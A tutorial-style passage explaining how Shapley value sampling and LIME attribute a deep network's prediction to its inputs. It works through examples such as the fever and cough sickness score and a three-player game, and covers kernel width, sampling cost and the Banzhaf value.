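# Shapley value sampling and LIME for deep networks: input interactions and the cost in model calls

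## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Shapley value sampling and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model, usually a deep neural network. Both use only the network's inputs and outputs, without examining its internal workings. They switch off parts of the input, run the network again on what remains, and use the changes in output to give each part a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to the prediction.

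*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of the patient's symptoms, each with a weight. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction.

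Most networks have several outputs, such as one probability for each class of object, so an attribution has to specify which output it concerns. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) defines an attribution method for a network with N inputs and a chosen output c as one that produces N numbers, each giving one input's contribution to c. People usually choose the class with the highest probability, but they can also choose a less probable class to find out whether the input held any evidence for it.

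An explanation like this is called local because it covers one patient or one photograph; a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A local explanation is also narrower than a causal claim. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that confusing attribution with causation is a major source of misreadings where the stakes are high. A large score for "cough" concerns only the model's output. Inferring what coughing does to the patient requires assumptions about how the data arose, which, according to the survey, researchers rarely state.

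### Gradients and removals

One of the two broad ways to obtain the scores is to pass gradients back through the network. A gradient is a slope that measures how fast the output changes as one input changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the slopes of that function can stand in for the weights. The paper computed these slopes by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks and carries derivatives from the output back to the input. A colour pixel has three slopes, one per channel, and the paper kept the largest in absolute size. The resulting map shows which pixels need the least change to move the class score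 the most, and computing it takes a single backward pass.

The other way is to change the input and observe the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest set of units in a late layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel changed the classifier's output more. So part of an image can strongly activate units inside the network and still affect the output less than another part does.

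*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods of this second family, including LIME and several Shapley methods, that all simulate the removal of inputs. They differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they turn the results into scores. Covert and his co-authors trace the underlying idea back to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", in which a thing's contribution is judged by comparing a case where it is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

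In practice, backpropagation requires access to the network's weights and internal connections, while removal only requires submitting inputs and reading the outputs, so it also works on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for scoring groups of inputs, applies removal to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a language model with private weights.

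The methods need a number to compare, but some models output text. A common solution, which Kang and colleagues also adopt, is to record the text the model wrote for the full input, then measure the probability the model assigns to that same text when parts of the input are removed. This requires an interface that reports probabilities. Without one, one can compare the new text with the original using a similarity measure, but the scores then also depend on that measure.

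### What counts as an input, and how to switch it off

Before scoring the inputs, one has to decide what counts as an input. In a table this is easy because each column is an input, such as a patient's age. In a text, an input can be a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit), a whole word, a sentence, or one of several documents given to the model. Kang and colleagues used words for film reviews and sentences for questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

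Images allow the widest choice of what to count as an input. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 inputs if every pixel counts separately. Few people could read an explanation with that many scores, and changing one pixel hardly alters a photograph. LIME therefore groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels and treats each patch as one input. Each patch gets a single score, which doesn't show how the pixels inside it contribute individually or interact.

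An explanation can use different units from the model it explains. A text classifier may represent each word as a long vector, while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of each word. Some model behaviour cannot be described in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent superpixels can express it.

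A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each input, where 1 means keep and 0 means switch off. Kang and colleagues use the six-word sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The mask 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 switches off "never", and the sentence's sentiment score changes from positive to negative. Six words allow 2⁶ = 64 masks, and each additional word doubles the number.

A network generally expects an input of a fixed form, so switching off part of the input means replacing it with something else, called the baseline. For a word, the baseline may be a placeholder token or a vector of zeros; for a column in a table, the average over the training data; for a patch of an image, plain grey, a blurred copy or the average colour of the neighbouring pixels. None of these is a perfect absence, because the network still processes the replacement as input, and a different baseline can produce different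 scores for the same prediction. Some methods avoid the problem by training a new model for every subset of inputs, but this is infeasible for a large network, and it would explain many other models besides the one in question.

Given a baseline, each mask produces one output. If S is the set of inputs that a mask keeps, v(S) is the model's output when the baseline replaces the rest. This is the ordinary prediction when S contains every input, and the output for the baseline alone when S is empty.

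A model call is one run of the network on one input. With a single fixed baseline, computing each v(S) takes one model call. Some methods instead draw many replacement values from the training data and average the outputs, so each v(S) takes one call per replacement. Model calls are a sensible measure of computation because running the network accounts for most of it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's running time depends on how long the model takes to make one prediction and on the number of masked inputs, but not on the size of the training set.

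### Two symptoms

An example with two inputs is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, invented a sickness score and asked people to divide the credit for it between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 for a person with neither symptom and 5 for a person with exactly one. Oddly, it is only 2 for a person with both. Keeping or switching off each symptom gives four masks, and these are all the values that v can take:

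| Fever | Cough | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| kept | off | 5 |
| off | kept | 5 |
| kept | kept | 2 |

The prediction to explain is the 2 in the last row. If the symptoms simply added up, a patient with both would score 10, so there is a shortfall of 8 that belongs to neither symptom alone. That shortfall is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two inputs the definition is

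v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither),

which here comes to 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8.

The formula is easier to read when rearranged as (v(both) − v(second)) − (v(first) − v(neither)). The first bracket is the effect of adding fever to a patient who already has a cough, 2 − 5 = −3. The second is the effect of adding fever to a patient with no symptoms, 5 − 0 = +5. The interaction is the difference between these effects, which is how much a cough changes the effect of fever. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out that this difference is zero when two inputs do not interact, since the effect of one is then the same with or without the other.

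A negative interaction means that each input adds less to the output when the other is present, and a positive interaction means that it adds more. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also interprets the sign this way. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1. Neither input has any effect without the other, because the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

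We have good reason to expect interactions in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that a sentiment classifier that handles negation properly must show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network that shows none needs fixing. When the sentence contains other words, one computes the same four-term difference with some set of those words kept in all four terms, and the result may depend on the set.

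The interaction between two inputs may also change with the scale of the output. Suppose two words each add 2 to a classifier's raw score, which starts at 0 and reaches 4 with both. On that scale they do not interact. If the logistic function converts the scores into probabilities, the output is roughly 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is about −0.28. It is negative because a probability cannot go above 1, so the second word adds less than the first. Ribeiro and colleagues explain probabilities, while Kang and colleagues use the raw score for sentiment, so their interactions are not directly comparable.

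### Switching off one input at a time

The obvious way to score fever and cough is to switch off one input, keep everything else, and note the change in the output, as Zeiler and Fergus did with images. Ancona and colleagues call this occlusion and define an input's score as the output for the full input minus the output without that input. Fever and cough each score 2 − 5 = −3.

These scores correctly describe the effect of removing one symptom, since removing either one from this patient raises the sickness score by 3. But they don't divide up the output, because they sum to −6 and the output is 2. Together they suggest that both symptoms lower the score, yet a patient with no symptoms has a lower score than this one.

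With two inputs, the occlusion scores always sum to v(both) − v(neither) plus the interaction, here 2 + (−8) = −6. Each symptom's score includes the full interaction, so the sum counts it twice. Adding each symptom separately to the empty input gives +5 and +5, a total of 10, which leaves the interaction out. When the interaction is zero, the two procedures agree, and the scores sum to v(both) − v(neither). This is why occlusion works well for linear models. Ancona and colleagues show that, for these models, it gives the same attributions as several more elaborate methods if the baseline is zero.

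Occlusion can also miss an input that matters. In Lundberg and Lee's second example, three men answer questions and together earn a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. Removing the first man lowers the earnings to $4, so he scores 1. Removing the second changes nothing, because the first man's 5 still counts. The second man therefore scores 0, like the third, although he would have earned $4 on his own. The three scores sum to 1, leaving $4 of the $5 unexplained.

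The three values that occlusion uses for the two symptoms, 2, 5 and 5, fit more than one model. For example, a different score could be 8 for a person with neither symptom, 5 with only one and 2 with both. Each symptom then lowers the score by 3 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is 2 − 5 − 5 + 8 = 0. Occlusion still gives −3 for each symptom. Distinguishing this model from one in which the symptoms interact strongly requires the fourth value, the score with both symptoms switched off at once.

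For n inputs, occlusion runs the model on n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible masks, once with all inputs present and once with each input removed. With two inputs, this omits only the mask that removes both, which would take one more model call. With twenty inputs, it covers 21 of 1,048,576 masks, and none of the 21 removes two inputs together. Methods that test combinations must choose which of the remaining masks to run and how to condense the outputs into one score per input. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on a random selection of masks. The Shapley value averages the change an input makes over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

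## How does Shapley value sampling work?

Two symptoms give only two orders to average over. Both start from a patient with neither symptom, whose sickness score is 0. If fever comes first, it raises the score to 5, and adding cough then lowers it to 2. If cough comes first, it adds 5, and fever then subtracts 3.

| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
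| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, and the two values add up to the patient's score of 2. Occlusion gave each symptom −3, and adding each symptom to the empty input gave +5. The Shapley value is the average of these two numbers because each symptom comes first in one order and last in the other.

### The formula

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work and that wants to pay each employee according to their contribution. To explain a network, we treat the inputs as the employees and v(S) as the profit.

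For a network with n inputs, the Shapley value φᵢ of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in output from adding i to S.

The first bracket weights that change by the share of all n! orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. The inputs in S can come in |S|! orders, and the n − |S| − 1 inputs after i can come in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the formula gives the same result as averaging the changes that i makes over every order, but it lists each set only once.

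Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, rewrite the weight as 1/n divided by the number of sets of the same size, which shows that every set size has the same total weight. With ten inputs, for example, the empty set has a weight of 1/10, while the 126 sets of four other inputs share a weight of 1/10 and get 1/1,260 each. The change that occlusion measures has a weight of 1/2 in the Shapley value when there are two inputs, but only 1/10 when there are ten.

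### Four properties

One could divide the output differently, for instance by giving every set the same weight. The argument for Shapley's rule is his proof that it is the only one with four particular properties.

The first is efficiency, which means the scores add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the baseline. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and the baseline, a plain grey image, 0.1, the scores of the photograph's superpixels sum to 0.8. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, argue that a fixed total makes scores easier to compare across predictions and models.

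Symmetry means that two inputs get equal scores if adding either one to any set of the other inputs changes the output by the same amount. Fever and cough are symmetric. If a network uses two words in a sentence interchangeably, they must also get equal scores.

Under the null player property, an input scores zero if it never changes the output, whichever other inputs are present. Of the three men who answer questions for money, the third never raises the earnings, so his Shapley value is $0. The second man also scored 0 under occlusion, but he is not a null player. His Shapley value is $2 and the first man's is $3, which add up to the full $5.

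This property concerns v, which depends on the method of removal as well as on the network. Some methods fill in a missing input with values that are likely given the remaining inputs. For example, if a person's weight is removed but their height is kept, the method fills in weights that are likely for someone of that height. Chen and colleagues point out that an input the network does not use can then receive credit if it correlates with one the network does use. This cannot happen with a fixed baseline, because switching an unused input on or off does not change the output.

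The last property is additivity. If the output is the sum of two functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. Multiplying the output by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant, so the scores for the average of two networks are the averages of their separate scores. Similarly, Chen and colleagues note that averaging v over many baselines gives Shapley values equal to the average of those for each baseline. But additivity doesn't carry over from a network's raw outputs to probabilities, because the logistic function is not linear.

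According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley himself used only three axioms, including a broader form of efficiency that also covers null players.

The four properties allow only one way to divide v among the inputs. To see why, one can split v into separate terms, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do. Each input has a term for its effect on its own, each pair has a term for its interaction, and each larger set has a term for the part of its joint effect that the smaller sets do not explain. Each term can be treated as a game whose value is zero unless all the inputs in its set are present. Inputs outside the set are null players, so they get nothing. Those inside are symmetric, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency the shares add up to the whole term. By additivity, each input's total is the sum of its shares over all the terms.

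An input's Shapley value is therefore its own effect plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. Fever has an effect of 5 on its own and an interaction of −8 with cough, so its Shapley value is 5 − 8/2 = 1.

### Why the exact value needs every mask

The formula for one input covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets S and uses two outputs for each, one with the input and one without it, which adds up to the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks. The formulas for the other inputs combine the same 2ⁿ outputs differently, so scoring every input takes no extra model calls. But every mask has some weight in the formula. If one output is missing and nothing is known about the network, that output could be any number, and the Shapley values would change with it.

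Thirty inputs have about a billion masks. Chen and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast exact method that works for every model. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and decision trees because their structure is known and simple.

The *Shapley Value Sampling* page in the documentation for Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, describes an exact version that goes through every order of the inputs. This takes n × n! evaluations for n inputs, and the page recommends it only for very small problems, such as those with fewer than seven inputs. Six inputs take 4,320 evaluations, although they have only 64 different masks.

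### Sampling the orders

*Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) proposed estimating the average from a random sample of orders. The procedure for a network with a fixed baseline is as follows.

1. Run the network on the baseline, with every input switched off.
2. Draw a random order of the inputs, with all n! orders equally likely.
3. Switch on the first input in the order, run the network, and record how much the output changed.
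4. Switch on the next input while keeping the earlier ones on, and record the change again. Continue until every input is on.
5. Go back to the baseline and repeat with a new random order, until there are m orders in total.
6. Average the m changes recorded for each input.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players, A, B and C, that is small enough to check by hand. The value is 0 with no players, 7 with A alone, 11 with B alone, 14 with C alone, 18 with A and B, 21 with A and C, 23 with B and C, and 25 with all three. If the random order is C, A, B, the value rises from 0 to 14, then to 21, then to 25, so the procedure records 14 for C, 7 for A and 4 for B. The table adds a second order and compares the average of the two with the exact answer.

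| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order C, A, B | 7 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Order B, C, A | 2 | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| Average of these two orders | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 | 25 |
| Average of all six orders | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 | 25 |

Every row adds up to 25 because the changes along an order add up to the difference between the last output and the first. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency exactly, even after a single order. A correct total is thus no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. In the third row, the total is correct even though C's score is too high by 1.67.

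### Error and cost

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. Every order is equally likely, so the expected change from an input in one random order is its average change over all orders, which is its Shapley value. Averaging m such changes does not change the expected value, but it reduces the spread of the estimate.

If σ is the standard deviation, across orders, of the change in the model's output when an input is added, the standard error of the estimate from m sampled orders is σ/√m. Halving the error takes four times as many orders, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The sampling error comes entirely from interactions between inputs. An input that doesn't interact with any other changes the output by the same amount in every order, so its σ is zero and one order gives its exact score.

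The two symptoms interact strongly, so an accurate estimate requires sampling many orders. Fever's change is +5 in half of the orders and −3 in the other half. Both values are 4 away from the mean of 1, so the standard deviation σ is 4. A standard error of 0.1 requires 4/√m = 0.1, which gives m = 1,600. Sampling is unnecessary here because there are only four masks to evaluate, but a network with hundreds of inputs can have equally strong interactions and far too many masks to evaluate them all.

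In practice σ is unknown, so one has to estimate it from the recorded changes or use a bound. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe bounds by Maleki and co-authors that hold for any number of orders and require only the range of possible changes. For example, a change in probability always lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random numbers, then guarantees that 738 orders bring a given input's score within 0.1 of the exact value with 95% probability. The same number of orders is enough for 10 inputs or 10,000, but each order takes more model calls when there are more inputs.

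Each order passes through n + 1 masks. The first and last are the baseline and the full input, which are the same for every order, so the network has to run on them only once. That leaves n − 1 new masks per order, and the total cost is

m(n − 1) + 2 model calls.

With 20 inputs and 25 orders, sampling takes 477 model calls, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact values. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image is an input, 25 orders take about 1.25 million calls, which is one reason to group pixels into superpixels. With 50 superpixels, 25 orders take 1,227 calls.

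### From game theory to a software library

Castro, Gómez and Tejada wrote about cooperative games in general. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the same kind of sampling to the predictions of classifiers. They had previously retrained the classifier for each set of inputs, but their 2010 method required no retraining.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" to argue for trying inputs in combination. It equals 1, and still does if either value is hidden, so occlusion would score both values 0. Their method instead averages the result over the possible values of whatever is hidden. With both values hidden, the result is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so the expected result is 3/4. Revealing either value raises this to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. Each value gets a score of 1/8, half of the total change of 1/4.

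Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, describe a version that samples the replacement values as well as the orders. To score one input, it draws a random order and a random example, then builds two hybrids of the random example and the example being explained. Both hybrids take the inputs earlier in the order from the explained example and the later ones from the random example. The scored input comes from the explained example in the first hybrid and from the random example in the second. The model's output on the first hybrid minus its output on the second is one sample. Averaging many samples gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value without computing any v(S) accurately.

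This version scores each input separately, so it can use more draws for inputs whose changes vary a lot, and the 2014 paper gives a rule for doing so. Chen and colleagues note that this can help a great deal when many inputs have little importance. However, every draw takes two model calls. Castro and colleagues instead follow each order from beginning to end, which uses each output twice, as the "after" for one input and the "before" for the next. This roughly halves the number of model calls and guarantees that the scores add up to the correct total, which separate estimates do not.

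Captum also follows each order from beginning to end. By default it uses 25 random orders and a baseline of zero, and it treats each number as a separate input unless the user groups them. An example on the same page uses 200 orders for a network with 16 inputs. By the formula above, this takes 3,002 calls, while evaluating every mask would take 65,536. The number of orders needed depends on σ, so the default of 25 is only a starting point. For fever and cough, 25 orders would give a standard error of 0.8 on a score of 1.

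### Pairing each order with its reverse

Paired sampling, also called antithetic sampling, removes much of this error. It follows each random order forwards and then backwards, and averages the two results. The reverse of "fever, cough" is "cough, fever", so a single pair covers both orders and gives the exact value of 1 for each symptom with four model calls.

Pairing an order with its reverse can also give exact results for networks with many inputs. Suppose a network has two-way interactions but no larger ones. When an input joins, the output changes by the input's own effect plus its interactions with the inputs already present. Every other input comes before it in exactly one of the two orders, so each interaction counts once across the pair. Averaging the two changes gives the input's own effect plus half of each of its two-way interactions, which is its Shapley value regardless of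 the starting order.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove this result, which the manual of the SHAP software library had already stated, because they found no proof in the literature. One pair takes 2n model calls, so a network with 20 inputs and no interactions among three or more of them would need 40 calls for exact values. One rarely knows in advance whether a network has such interactions, but comparing the scores from two different pairs is a partial check. Different scores prove that there is an interaction among at least three inputs, but equal scores don't rule one out, because both pairs may happen to treat it the same way.

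Larger interactions do not cancel in the same way. A, B and C have a three-way interaction of −5, which appears only when the last of the three joins. In the order C, A, B, the −5 goes to B, and in the reverse order B, A, C, it goes to C. Averaging the two orders gives half of it to B, half to C and none to A, while the exact values split it equally among all three. The paired scores are 7 for A, 7.5 for B and 10.5 for C, against exact values of 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33.

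In an example from Mayer and Wüthrich, the output is the sum of two parts, one with two inputs that interact only with each other and one with three inputs inside an exponential function. A single pair of orders gave the exact scores for the first two inputs. For one of the other three, it gave 1.48 instead of the exact 0.60, so that part of the function would need many more pairs.

Sometimes pairing doesn't improve the estimate. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The changes along any order are +1, −1 and +1. Reversing the order leaves the same input in the middle, so the second set of scores is identical to the first and the extra calls add no information. Pairing works better for the models that people usually explain. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which it was nearly as accurate as the best of several more complicated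 sampling schemes. Pairing also works for methods that sample masks instead of orders, such as KernelSHAP, which can pair each mask with its complement.

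## What does LIME estimate, and when does it return Shapley values?

LIME also runs the network on masked inputs, but it doesn't follow orders or record what each added input changes. It fits a linear model, the surrogate, to the outputs for a random selection of masks, and reports the surrogate's coefficients as the scores. For n inputs the surrogate is

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is the mask's entry for input i. The coefficient wᵢ is the amount that input i adds to g, and this amount is the same whichever other inputs are present. A network has no such restriction. If its inputs interact, the surrogate has to be wrong for some masks, and LIME's settings determine which ones.

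### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following procedure for one class of one prediction.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can interpret, such as words or superpixels.
2. Draw a random mask, by first drawing how many parts to keep and then drawing which ones.
3. Replace the switched-off parts with the baseline, run the network, and record the probability of the class.
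4. Give the mask a weight, which is larger the closer the masked input is to the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N masks, at a cost of N model calls.
6. Select at most K parts with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
7. Fit the coefficients of the selected parts by weighted least squares.

The last step chooses the coefficients that make this loss as small as possible:

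loss = Σ π(z) × [v(z) − g(z)]²

The sum runs over the drawn masks, v(z) is the network's output for mask z, and π(z) is the mask's weight. The rule for the weights is called the kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is a distance between the masked input and the original. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The original has a distance of 0 and so a weight of 1, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If D² is the number of inputs switched off, a mask that switches off ten has a weight of 0.33 when σ is 3 and 0.000045 when σ is 1. The surrogate therefore depends almost entirely on masks that keep nearly every input when the kernel is narrow, while a wide kernel gives all masks nearly equal weight.

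The number of masks, N, affects how much the scores vary from run to run. K keeps the explanation short enough to read. To find the K parts, LIME starts with a Lasso penalty so large that every coefficient is zero, then lowers it until K coefficients are nonzero. The penalty also shrinks these coefficients, so the last step refits them without it. This selection can keep one input and drop another that the network treats identically. With K = 1, LIME would list either fever or cough for the patient with both, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the other symptom matters just as much.

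The published software differs from this description. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the image version keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, so most masks keep about half of the image. By default, it fits a coefficient for every superpixel using ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients. Its kernel uses cosine distance, with a width of 0.25 and an extra factor of 2 in the denominator of the exponent. This kernel gives a mask a weight of 0.98 if it removes a tenth of the superpixels, 0.50 if it removes half and 0.02 if it removes nine tenths.

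### How the kernel changes the scores for fever and cough

With only two symptoms, we can work out LIME's answer by hand for every kernel width, though this calculation is not a published result. It uses each of the four masks once, with no penalty or feature selection. Each symptom that a mask removes multiplies its weight by a, so the mask that keeps both symptoms has weight 1, each mask that keeps one has weight a, and the mask that keeps neither has weight a². If D² is the number of removed symptoms, a = exp(−1/σ²).

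Because each symptom contributes its own factor to the weight, the least-squares coefficient for fever is the weighted average output with fever minus the weighted average output without it. With fever, the outputs are 2 and 5, which average (2 + 5a)/(1 + a). Without it, they are 5 and 0, which average 5/(1 + a). The difference is

w = (−3 + 5a)/(1 + a) = −3 + 8a/(1 + a)

and cough has the same coefficient.

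| a | Score of each symptom | Surrogate's output with neither symptom | Surrogate's output for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 3.56 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | −2.27 | 6.61 | 2.07 |
| close to 0 | −3 | 8 | 2 |

The model and the patient are the same in every row, but each symptom's LIME score falls from 1 to −3. The score is zero at a = 0.6, which corresponds to a width σ of about 1.4, even though either symptom alone raises the sickness score from 0 to 5.

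The scores in the last row are the same as occlusion's. The surrogate outputs 8 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both, which is the additive model that occlusion could not distinguish from the real one. A narrow kernel makes the surrogate accurate close to the patient, but only because the fit gives almost no weight to the mask that would reveal the interaction. With equal weights, in the first row, the surrogate is off by 2 for every mask and accounts for only 11% of the variance in the output.

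Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the example. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled masks and showing it to the user. This helps when the kernel is wide, but with a narrow kernel the weighted error can be close to zero even when an interaction is as large as this one.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes an equivalent procedure that makes the role of the kernel width easier to see. Multiplying a mask's weight by a for each removed input gives the same surrogate, apart from a rescaling of any penalty, as using no weights but keeping each input with probability q = 1/(1 + a). So when cough is present with probability q, the average effect of fever is −3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 8q. For any number of inputs, an input's coefficient is its marginal contribution, averaged over random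 sets that include each of the other inputs with probability q. The probability q is 1/2 under equal weights and approaches 1 as the kernel narrows.

### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of masks grows, the sampling noise averages out and LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values. Garreau and co-authors derived formulas for these values for the tabular, text and image versions of LIME. The proofs assume no penalty and no selection of K inputs, but the formulas closely match experiments that use the software's default ridge penalty.

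Linear models are an obvious test for LIME, since their weights already show what matters. The first analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covered a version of LIME for tabular data that measures distance between the actual numerical values. One of the models tested had ten inputs but used only two, with the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂. LIME gave those two inputs scores of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight scores close to zero. The inputs and signs were right, but the two scores differed almost threefold in size even though the slopes were equal in size. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second input's score vanish, while the first stayed well above zero.

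Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) later found, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, that this failure does not occur in the default software for tables. The software divides each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data, and counts an input as kept if the randomly drawn value falls in the same bin as the original. For a linear model, the resulting scores are proportional to the model's weights and do not depend on the kernel width.

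LIME's scores depend on the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model with ten inputs and an example whose values lay near the centre of each column's range. Changing the number of bins from four to five made all ten scores nearly zero. With five equal bins, each value falls in the middle bin, and the average value across the other four bins is about the same as in the middle one. Keeping an input in its bin therefore makes almost no difference, on average, to a linear model's output.

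Two people whose values fall in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. The scores therefore can't add up to the exact prediction for both.

Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for a linear model on images, LIME's score for a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and its baseline. This sum is also the superpixel's occlusion score and its Shapley value, and it does not depend on the kernel width.

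LIME's score for a superpixel depends on how much it differs from its baseline. By default, the software replaces each superpixel with its own average colour, which barely changes a patch of clear blue sky, so the patch gets a score near zero even if the network relies on it heavily. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this can happen with non-linear models too.

Words can interact even in a linear text classifier, depending on how it represents a document. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) studied classifiers that use TF-IDF, which gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. Because the values are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, deleting one word raises the values of all the others. LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the model's weight for the word times its TF-IDF value in the full document. The factor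 is above 1 because LIME tests each word mostly in shortened documents, where its scaled value is larger.

Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline. They ran both methods on 1,000 images per network and measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both methods' top five divided by the number in either top five. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer trained on small images, and fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network. For three larger networks trained on photographs it was 0.43, 0.42 and 0.35, compared with about 0.05 for superpixels chosen at random.

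If a smooth network's superpixels did not interact, both methods, computed exactly, would score each superpixel by the change in output from switching it on. Some of the disagreement must come from sampling noise and from approximating the average gradient with 20 points. But the overlap declines with larger networks, as one would expect if their superpixels interact more.

Interactions also make the width matter in real models. When Mardaoui and Garreau explained a prediction about one document at different widths, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose it. Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same reversal for one input of a model trained on wine data.

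Garreau and von Luxburg also state that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel narrows. Their experiments show this, but their formula does not imply it. The formula gives a linear model the same coefficients at every width. For other models, a little algebra shows that each coefficient approaches an average effect of changing one input alone, just as the scores for fever and cough approach −3. The drop to zero more likely comes from the ridge penalty, which the experiments kept at its default strength. When nearly all the weights are tiny, the penalty outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues explain near-zero coefficients in LIME the same way.

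How often this happens depends on the distance as well as the width, so a width reported without its distance is of little use. Tan and colleagues combine a width of 0.25 with a distance that counts removed superpixels, so removing even one reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, an image with half removed keeps a weight of 0.50 at the same width, and the default penalty hardly matters.

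### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

With a very wide kernel, LIME's score for a superpixel is the average output over all masks that keep it minus the average output over all masks that switch it off. Each mask that keeps the superpixel can be paired with one that differs only in switching it off, so the score is the superpixel's marginal contribution averaged over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other superpixels, with equal weight on each set. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value and use it to measure the power of voters.

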